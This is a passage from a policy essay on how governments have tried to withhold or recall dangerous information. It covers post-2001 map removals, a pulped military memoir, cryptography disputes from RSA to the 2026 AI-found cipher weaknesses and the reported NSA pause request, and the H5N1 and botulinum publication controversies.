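After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies removed large amounts of material from public view because they feared terrorists might use it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its whole website offline for a time. The Geological Survey recalled a disc with data on public water supplies, and the Government Printing Office told more than 300 libraries to destroy their copies. The printing office was unusually well placed to do this because it knew which libraries had received the disc through its distribution scheme, and publications in that scheme remain federal property.

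For most of the material, nobody had checked whether removing it would make an attack harder. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and images for the military, paid RAND, a research organisation, to find out. For *Mapping the Risks* (2004), RAND's researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices and programmes that published maps, coordinates, aerial images or similar data. From the data these offices and programmes published, they chose 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about places such as dams, refineries and airports.

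The researchers assessed whether an attacker could use each dataset and whether he could get the same information elsewhere. Fewer than 6 per cent of the datasets looked useful. Fewer than 1 per cent, or six at most, looked both useful and unavailable from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn these or put them behind passwords. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

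Few datasets were unique. For example, the location of an oil platform off California appeared on a federal agency's map, a commercial nautical chart and a map from Santa Barbara County. Hiding it would be pointless, and also impractical because ships have to avoid the platform. RAND's researchers also noted that an attacker can change his plan to suit the information he has. If he cannot find out where the control room is, he can choose a larger bomb or a different building.

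RAND left open the possibility that withdrawing some information could be useful. An attacker can find out where a refinery is from many sources, but few describe its interior layout or how its guards work. The researchers thought agencies should look more closely at such details, and at weak points that are not obvious, such as a place where a power grid depends on a single link. They also wanted agencies to consider the drawbacks of secrecy, since people who live beside a chemical plant or dig near a gas pipeline have good reason to know where it is.

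The researchers did not examine what an attacker might learn by combining several datasets, which is close to what the government had feared in Morland's case. They chose the 629 datasets by judgement rather than at random, though they were looking for dangerous ones, which should have raised the percentages. They also worked after the first removals, so the sample may not include material that agencies pulled in the autumn of 2001. The findings are therefore good evidence that most federal maps still online were harmless, but weaker evidence about what the agencies had already taken down.

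### *Operation Dark Heart*, 2010

Anthony Shaffer, an Army Reserve officer, wrote *Operation Dark Heart*, a memoir of his intelligence work in Afghanistan. Army reviewers cleared the manuscript early in 2010, and St. Martin's Press printed about 10,000 copies. That summer the Defense Intelligence Agency, for which Shaffer had worked, read the book and objected that it contained classified information. Other intelligence agencies agreed. By then the publisher had sent out review copies.

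The Pentagon could not simply order St. Martin's to pulp a book that the Army had approved, so in September it bought about 9,500 copies for roughly $47,000 and destroyed them. St. Martin's cooperated and published a second edition with the disputed passages blacked out.

The *New York Times* had obtained a copy of the first edition, and its reporters compared it with the censored one. The censors had blacked out "the Fort", a familiar nickname for the headquarters of the National Security Agency, and the John Wayne film that Shaffer's cover name came from. Some deletions may have been more important, but anyone with both editions could now find them quickly. In 2013 the Pentagon accepted that Shaffer could publish many of the blacked-out passages.

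The purchase kept most buyers from reading the original text, which would have been of some use if casual readers were the main danger. But a foreign intelligence service needed only one of the review copies, and the news coverage gave it a reason to look for one. The coverage also gave the public a reason to buy a memoir that might otherwise have sold modestly.

### Recalls that may have worked

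The most promising examples of recall involve obscure paper documents. In 1998 Congress told the Department of Energy to look for nuclear secrets that other agencies had released by mistake. The department's report on releases before that date described an audit of about 948,000 pages, of which some 14,890 contained nuclear weapons information. The department believed some of this information would have helped an adversary obtain a weapon of mass destruction. The National Archives withdrew the documents and locked them up again.

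The designs dated from the late 1950s and early 1960s. Officials argued in Government Executive's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified* (2000) that old designs could still be dangerous because they are simpler, which gives a beginner a better chance of making one work. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the discovery would affect declassification more than the spread of nuclear weapons. If he was right, the recall succeeded partly because there was little danger to begin with.

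Still, the circumstances for a recall were about as good as they get. The pages sat in boxes among many thousands of others, and a reader would have had to recognise what they were. The Archives brings boxes to readers on request, so its staff may be able to find out whether anyone has asked for a particular one, which nobody could do at Los Alamos.

A recall can also work when one person has the document and agrees to return it. Abel describes a researcher who received declassified papers from the National Archives and sent them back when the Archives asked. The government classified eleven of the pages and kept them, although officials had assured him that he would get everything back. The *Washington Post* covered the story in April 1982 and reported later that month that the Air Force had abandoned the attempt to reclassify old documents. At a congressional hearing that year, two officials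 declined to rule out using deception to recover papers. Anyone who heard about this would have had good reason to photocopy documents before returning them.

The journalist James Bamford refused to return 250 pages that the Justice Department had released to him about its investigation of illegal wiretapping by the National Security Agency. After a change of administration, officials had classified the pages, demanded them back and threatened to use the Espionage Act against him. Bamford published the information in *The Puzzle Palace*, his book about the agency, and prosecutors never charged him. Officials knew who had the pages in both cases, but they could recover them only from the man who cooperated.

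The Kennedy Presidential Library handled its own mistake more carefully. In 2002 its staff realised they might have declassified records they had no authority to release, and reviewers flagged 405 documents. The staff reviewed these again and withdrew only about half while other agencies checked them all. The auditors found no clearly wrongful withdrawals in their sample from the library. Even so, the agencies eventually cleared 319 of the 405 for release in full. Careful staff can avoid pointless withdrawals, but they can't tell whether someone had already read the remaining documents.

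### Why successes are hard to see

Aid discovered the withdrawals at the National Archives because he had kept photocopies. Without them, he might not have noticed the gap, and if nobody had ever copied the records, nobody would have noticed. The recalls that become public therefore tend to be those in which copies survived, which are also the most likely to fail. When a researcher quietly returns a document, historians have nothing to find, and the agency that recovered it has no wish to publicize its contents.

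Official figures on reclassification were incomplete. Agencies were supposed to report every reclassification to the Information Security Oversight Office from March 2003. They had reported none by the time the audit began, although the auditors found more than 162 likely ones in their sample alone. In 2015 Abel could find no government-wide statistics, and he thought the handful of cases that the office reported each year was a severe undercount.

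Some failures also go unnoticed. If a foreign agent copied the Los Alamos report in 1976, he would have kept quiet, and the government could have put the report back in its vault and counted the recall as a success. Other recalls look successful only because nobody wanted the document. The well-known failures and apparent successes therefore can't show how often recalls work. They are better evidence of what helps a recall succeed, such as a small number of copies and a complete list of holders who are willing to give them up.

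The audit made it easier to track the records that agencies removed from the National Archives' shelves. The Archives' *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* began a public quarterly account of these removals, starting with April to June 2006. It did not cover documents that agencies deleted from their own websites or asked private individuals to return.

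## What does the long dispute over cryptography research show?

Officials had some control over the archive records and the army memoir because both came from government service. Cryptographers, who design and break codes, mostly work for universities and companies, which makes their field the closest precedent for AI safety research. Their findings are mathematics that a colleague can copy out in a few pages. A proof that a code is weak, like the invented chatbot paper, helps both attackers and defenders. Since 1977 American officials have tried to restrict such findings through export law, patent law and informal requests. In late 2026 they faced two AI companies whose researchers had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

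### From a warning letter to voluntary review, 1977–1981

Until the 1970s most serious American work on codes took place at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Academics then began to publish on public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Three MIT researchers devised the best-known system, RSA, in 1977. It lets anyone encrypt a message using a public number that is the product of two large primes. Decrypting the message is easy only for someone who knows the primes, and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to work them out from the product.

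On 7 July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published many of the new papers. He warned that authors might need a licence to publish their work or present it at an international symposium that October, because the arms export rules then covered cryptographic equipment and technical data about it. He wrote as an ordinary member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but reporters soon found out. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

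The letter made people cautious before any court had considered the law. MIT paused mailing the RSA paper to thousands of *Scientific American* readers who had asked for a copy. At Stanford, a university lawyer thought publication was legal but could not promise to protect students if prosecutors disagreed, so Martin Hellman presented papers on behalf of two of his students. Prosecutors charged nobody. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, but this advice did not become public until congressional hearings in 1980.

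George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, faced restrictions under patent law instead. He applied for a patent on an encryption device and in April 1978 received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act, although another federal agency, the National Science Foundation, had helped fund his research. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June. A group of inventors in Seattle, who also received an order in April, for a voice scrambler, waited until October for the government to lift theirs.

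Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, worried that open research would help foreign governments improve the codes his agency had to break, or would expose weaknesses in American codes. At his urging, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members were the NSA's general counsel and people from the main mathematical, computing and engineering societies. Baum was one of its two chairmen.

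In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary pre-publication review rather than the compulsory system it had also considered. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which would promptly suggest any changes, cuts or delays and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. If an author disagreed, a five-member committee would read the paper and make a recommendation. The author could ignore both the agency and the committee.

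Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. In *The Case Against Restraints on Nongovernmental Research in Cryptography* (1981), he called the NSA's efforts "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful, and chilling". He argued that businesses and private citizens, who were starting to keep sensitive records on computers, would not get the good encryption they needed if the best mathematicians avoided the subject. He also doubted that anyone could restrict cryptography without interfering with neighbouring parts of mathematics and computer science. He thought the NSA should protect its advantage by doing better research than everyone else.

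Some cryptographers sent in their papers, and by most accounts the agency asked for few changes. This is weak evidence that the system protected much, because anyone who expected an objection could choose not to submit, and nobody could count the papers that mathematicians decided not to write. Cryptographers also founded an international association in 1982 and held conferences in several countries, so the review, which only Americans felt any duty to use, covered a shrinking share of the field. The scheme gradually fell out of use.

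The government had more influence over research that had not yet begun. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, learned that the National Science Foundation would not pay for part of his proposed project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman feared that the NSA's money would come with restrictions, and he complained. Newspapers reported the dispute, and the foundation eventually agreed to pay. A less famous researcher might have accepted the NSA's money or chosen a different research topic.

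### Restrictions that came too late

Adi Shamir, another of RSA's inventors, and Amos Fiat worked at the Weizmann Institute in Israel on a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. Suppose a smart card stores a secret number *s*. Its public number *v* is the remainder after dividing *s*² by *n*, where *n* is the product of two primes that only the card's issuer knows. To identify itself, the card picks a random number *r* and sends the remainder after dividing *r*² by *n*. The card reader then requests, at random, either *r* or the remainder of *r* × *s*. Neither answer alone reveals *s*, but the reader can check the one it receives by squaring it and comparing the result with the numbers it already has. An impostor can prepare for only one of the two requests, so he has a one in two chance of passing each round and about a one in a million chance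 of passing twenty.

Fiat and Shamir applied for a US patent on their method in July 1986 and presented it at a conference in California the following month. The patent office imposed a secrecy order in January 1987 at the US Army's request. The inventors were supposed to warn Americans who knew about the method that they could go to prison for disclosing it, although audiences in several countries had already heard about it. American researchers and journalists took up the case, and the government rescinded the order within weeks. Several accounts credit the NSA itself with getting it lifted.

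It is hard to see what the Army hoped to gain. The method's obvious use was to prevent fraud, the inventors were Israelis working in Israel, and the work was already public. Officials seem to have issued the order after looking at the application, without checking what the inventors had done since filing it. This is a general weakness of secrecy orders, because inventors can lecture on their work while the patent office processes the application.

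In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who worked at the company. The paper described encryption methods that ran quickly on ordinary computers, and Xerox had sent it to the agency while seeking permission to export the software. Xerox agreed not to publish, but copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed government control of cryptography. In July he posted it to an internet discussion group that thousands of computers carried. The government took no action against him, and Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

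Xerox had done everything the NSA asked, but it had no authority over some of the people who had copies. The request might have succeeded if it had come before Merkle sent the paper to his colleagues, or if Gilmore had worked for Xerox.

Legal action can even disclose the information it is meant to suppress. In August 2008 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs Boston's public transport, obtained a court order against three MIT students who planned to describe flaws in its fare cards at Defcon, a hacking conference. The organisers had already given attendees a disc with the students' slides. The authority's lawyers then attached the students' confidential report on the flaws to their court papers, where anyone could read it. A second judge let the order lapse ten days after the first had imposed it.

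### The car-key injunction, 2013–2015

Volkswagen acted earlier and had more success. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands had studied Megamos Crypto, the system many cars use to check electronically that the driver has the right key. They found several ways to recover a key's 96-bit secret. The USENIX Security conference accepted their paper for August 2013.

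The researchers had practised coordinated disclosure by notifying the chip's manufacturer roughly nine months before the conference. Volkswagen found out much later and asked the High Court in London to block publication. It argued that the researchers had obtained the secret algorithm improperly, by reverse-engineering software that locksmiths, and possibly thieves, used to program car keys. The researchers replied that anyone had been able to buy the software since 2009. They refused an offer to publish without the algorithm, because other scientists could not have checked their work without it.

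Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction on 25 June 2013. He acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The conference went ahead without the paper. The parties settled, and the researchers published the paper in August 2015 after removing one sentence.

The injunction delayed publication by two years because all the authors were known, their universities obeyed the court, and the full paper was not yet circulating. None of this was true of Merkle's paper by the time Gilmore had it. But the judge could not take the locksmiths' software off the market, so a thief with enough skill could still extract the algorithm from it. The delay also did little for carmakers, who could not send out an update for the keys of cars already on the road. It probably helped mainly by keeping a ready-made explanation from less skilled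 thieves.

Another judge had reached the opposite conclusion about a similar paper. In July 2008 a court in Arnhem refused to stop Radboud researchers, including Garcia, from publishing flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in travel cards and building passes. The judge reasoned that any damage would result from the sale of a defective chip, not from an article about it.

### Bernstein's case

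Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. American export rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint and cannot be run backwards. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed an arms export licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995.

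The rules drew some strange distinctions between a method and an artefact. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it but refused to let him export a disc containing the same code, even though anyone abroad could make the disc by typing in the code from the book.

In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for Bernstein, holding that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence almost at will, had no firm deadline for deciding, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The majority did not hold that all software is protected speech or that the government could never restrict encryption.

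In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, allowing people to put encryption source code online if they notified officials, and the larger panel never heard the case. A lower court dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands.

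Bernstein could sue because officials had told him in writing that he needed a licence. Nobody could have brought the same case over Merkle's paper, because Xerox had agreed to an informal NSA request, and a court cannot strike down a request that has no legal force.

### Two secrets that held for a time

Officials have sometimes kept a cryptographic discovery secret for years by acting before anyone wrote a paper about it. In the 1970s IBM designed DES, which became the US government's encryption standard. By 1974 its designers had discovered an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ to work out the key. IBM made DES resistant to the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the reason for that part of the design secret.

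Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered the attack and began publishing it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed four years later that his team had known about it all along. The secret had lasted some 16 years and had left other designers unaware of the danger. FEAL, a cipher that Japanese engineers published in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable to the attack.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a shorter lead over outside researchers. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician there, worked out what was essentially RSA in 1973. The MIT researchers found the same method four years later, although GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. Both organisations kept their own staff quiet, but they could not control how soon an outsider would have the same idea.

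### The published findings of 2026

AI has made that harder to predict. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to vetted organisations. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected systems in use. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the company gave advance copies to government and industry and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's developers.

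On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, this time on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a repeating grid of points, and in cryptography it may have hundreds of dimensions, which makes certain questions about the points extremely hard to answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had chosen two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures that should withstand future quantum computers large enough to break RSA.

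One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the mathematical problems behind these two standards faster than earlier methods, but only when the keys are far larger than any in use. At real key sizes it is much slower than existing attacks, according to Anthropic's statement in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Independent reviewers estimated that the number of quantum operations needed to break today's encryption this way would be at least 302 digits long, though they expected the attack to improve, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, but that the other three papers had made it more confident in a slower kind of lattice system with less internal structure.

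NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shown drafts of the papers to outside cryptographers and the US government. Several of the readers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, which issued its own assessment when the papers came out. This roughly matched the pre-publication review that the Study Group had proposed in 1981, except that Anthropic consulted independent academics as well as the government. The papers were then made freely available online. However, the reviewers had an easy case because nobody can use the attack.

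### The unpublished findings

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed other "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, as Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported. In a separate statement, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber director's office said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" but urged a quick move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supported the call the same day.

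*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) wrongly connected the warning with the lattice papers, an understandable mistake because they were the only new findings that anyone could read. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

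The companies said they had promptly told the government about the findings and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

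Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, supported the central claim. After the NSA briefed the centre, he told the *Financial Times* that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The centre said the discovery concerned algorithms other than the lattice systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

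The companies and two governments have confirmed that the weaknesses exist. They have not said which algorithms are affected, how much work an attack would take, or whether both companies found the same flaw. Outside cryptographers could assess the threat from the lattice attack, but here they have nothing to examine, so they cannot judge whether the threat is really remote.

### The NSA's reported request

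The evidence for what the NSA asked the companies to do is weaker. On 3 December the *New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays that the request came weeks earlier, before the public rumours began, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* gives much the same account, but it summarises a German news report and adds no independent confirmation.

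VandeHei (2026) also reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this work. He did not name his sources. He wrote that private talks had been going on since the summer, that Google was involved to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. He said the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He approved of the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models, which he compared to a secret system of regulation. Part of that scrutiny takes place under a confidential testing framework.

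The joint statement does not mention a request to pause. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that the companies seemed to confirm that their tests were continuing, and that the NSA had not immediately responded to AFP's questions. The companies did write in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but that could describe either ordinary research or the work of one small team monitored by the NSA.

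Whatever the NSA asked for, the restriction came before publication. The companies had not released the methods, so officials had nothing to recover. No one has reported a secrecy order or formal classification. If the press accounts are right, the NSA went further than it had with the Study Group, which dealt only with finished manuscripts. It also had far fewer people to persuade, because two or three companies had the models in 2026, whereas in 1981 it had needed the cooperation of mathematicians at dozens of universities.

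### What the rumours gave away

The secret began to leak before any official spoke. Anthropic described its lattice results in mid-November at an MIT workshop, which was invitation-only according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, and rumours soon spread. On 27 November Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, wrote that a major breakthrough was coming that would not endanger systems in use. That week he also wrote that he was almost certain, from several reliable sources, that AI companies were sitting on one or more cryptographic bombshells, according to ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי*, which relayed a *Guardian* report of 28 November. The next day an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the review group's website without explaining it. By the time he said he had not meant it as an announcement, people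 were speculating that AI had broken the internet's encryption.

The lattice papers appeared to settle the matter. NPR reported that the fears had proved unfounded, and Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* traced the rumours to the lattice results. For about two days, this coverage was less accurate than the well-informed rumours. Anthropic's reassurance was accurate about the papers it had published, but it did not cover the findings it was withholding, and readers had no way to know that these existed.

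Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen the lattice research early, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. Anthropic was about to publish the research anyway, so it could have announced a date and stated in one sentence that the results threatened no working system. Such reassurance is harder to offer about a finding that has to stay secret.

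In early December, the rumours and official statements revealed that unreleased AI models had helped find real weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on, but they did not reveal a method. The companies also narrowed the search by ruling out the post-quantum standards. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". Globes' *אנתרופיק ו-OpenAI* reports that, when asked which systems might be affected, he pointed to RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used public-key system. Anthropic and OpenAI have not confirmed this.

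This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The names of the algorithms probably helped a rival very little, because code-breakers have been attacking RSA for nearly fifty years. The news that current AI methods can make progress where people had been stuck is more useful, since a rival government can infer from it that the attack may justify the computing time. But officials could hardly have withheld that news, because they wanted thousands of organisations to replace their encryption quickly, and few would have hurried without being told why.

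### Can the companies keep the method secret?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thought that officials should not try to slow the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published on 4 December, welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics. She considered responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if defenders need time, but she distinguished this from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have openly tried and failed to break it, and she did not believe that a few American companies could keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's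 reputation.

The companies cited her in their joint statement to argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her article supports continuing to test their models and withholding an attack while people replace the vulnerable systems. It gives less support to indefinite secrecy, because the open scrutiny she values requires outsiders to see the work eventually.

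Some evidence supports her view that others will find the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within a few months, and the MIT team repeated Cocks's discovery after only four years. But both companies have enormous computing resources and some of the most capable models in the world. Their success suggests that a comparable competitor could do the same, but it is much weaker evidence that a criminal group or a government with weaker models could.

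Such a government might prefer to steal the work, and Goldwasser's argument about independent discovery does not cover theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared Chinese theft. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that security assessments had placed both companies at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. A company at that level can probably resist conventional hackers but not the most capable foreign intelligence services. If that is correct, each new attack the companies discover is one more that a spy could steal, and a pause makes some sense even if rivals will eventually make the same discoveries. Weak security also makes it risky to rely on secrecy for long.

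The method does not have to stay secret forever, but replacing encryption is slow. Otto reported that an executive order had moved the federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. Smaller organisations may not know where all their old encryption is. IBM kept its secret for longer than this would take, but no competitor with a similar machine was looking for the same thing. New encryption also does not protect messages that have already been intercepted, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

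## How has biology handled papers judged dangerous?

Biology has no counterpart to the nuclear category of Restricted Data, so the US government can't treat a university's description of a virus as born secret. Officials who worry about a biology paper have usually asked its authors and the journal to change or delay it, much as the NSA did with cryptographers. Grants give officials more influence over biologists than they had over mathematicians, because dangerous biology usually needs an expensive laboratory, and the funder can refuse to pay for the experiment.

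### The bird flu papers, 2011–2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that some virologists thought these figures exaggerated the danger because they left out mild infections. The virus did not spread easily between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

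Two teams with US government funding tried to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that he called the experiment "stupid" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature* in October, according to *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. After the Malta talk, a reviewer could still try to keep the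 method secret, but it was already public that H5N1 could spread this way.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read both papers. The board had no legal power to stop publication or order changes, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes. In December its members unanimously advised against full publication. They wanted the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and to share the full version only with people who had a legitimate need.

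This advice depended on an organisation being willing to decide which scientists in which countries could see the details, and to check their identities. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was common had an especially good claim to the details, since they might find the same mutations in local poultry. But Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international way to pass on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on", according to *One Study, Two Paths* (2012).

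Releasing a version only to selected readers also faced legal obstacles. That version might lose the export exemption for published research, and sending it abroad could then require a licence. If a federal agency kept the full text, journalists could have requested it under freedom of information law.

In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka supplied more data and revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

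The board met on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority no longer thought that either paper would help anyone cause harm soon. They believed Fouchier's mutations had not produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials look for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. They feared that withholding the mutations would damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on.

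The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus seemed as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted that the work would help surveillance, because H5N1 might evolve differently in the wild and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The two sides disagreed mainly about the biology, and two days of discussion did not settle how the virus would behave in people.

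The board's official reason for changing its mind was the new data, but Berns's account suggests another. Once redaction looked unworkable, the members had to choose between full publication and none, and a member who had favoured a partial version in December might well have preferred full publication. The board's report did not give this reason, though it did call for a way to share sensitive findings with vetted people.

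*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June (Pandemic Information News, *Flu Researcher Ron Fouchier Loses Legal Fight Over H5N1 Studies*, 2013). The delay of several months did not keep the method secret, but the controversy pushed the government to act. In June 2007, the board had proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. On 29 March 2012, the government launched a policy requiring agencies to review the risks of research on 15 pathogens and toxins (CIDRAP, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*).

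### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government could not rely on an American advisory board to control a paper from Rotterdam. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish, because officials saw this as "the only instrument available", according to slides that the UN's disarmament office hosts on the Dutch debate (UNODA, 2021). His original manuscript had already gone to *Science* the previous autumn.

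CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

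Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the principle that scientists need an export licence to publish. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need permission, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. The judges held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one.

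Fouchier's decision to apply for a licence made it harder to establish whether he needed one. To get a clear answer, a Dutch scientist would probably have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution. US officials would have struggled to demand a licence at all, because a manuscript there generally counts as published once it is submitted to a journal.

### Two papers on botulinum toxin

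In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, into the American milk supply. They estimated that an attack could poison hundreds of thousands of people and recommended better security and testing at dairies. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted their paper and sent advance copies to journalists.

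It was only then, in late May, that an official at the US health department asked the academy not to publish, calling the paper a "road map for terrorists". The journal postponed it, but Wein set out his argument in the *New York Times* a few days later. After meeting officials, the academy published the paper in late June. Its president, Bruce Alberts, argued in an editorial that the important information was already easy to find and that the analysis would help defenders, but the department still disagreed.

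The request delayed publication by about a month, during which the journalists kept their copies. The department also had a conflict of interest. It oversees the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Wein and Liu wanted to make the FDA's voluntary guidelines on milk security compulsory. Suppressing the paper would have spared the government some criticism as well as reducing whatever risk there was.

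In 2013, researchers at California's public health department described an unusual strain of the botulism bacterium in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. After consulting federal agencies, they chose to withhold the toxin's gene sequence until someone had developed a treatment. They had found the strain in a sick infant and believed it produced a new type of toxin, which they called type H. Existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against it, and a skilled person with the sequence might have been able to make the toxin without obtaining the bacterium.

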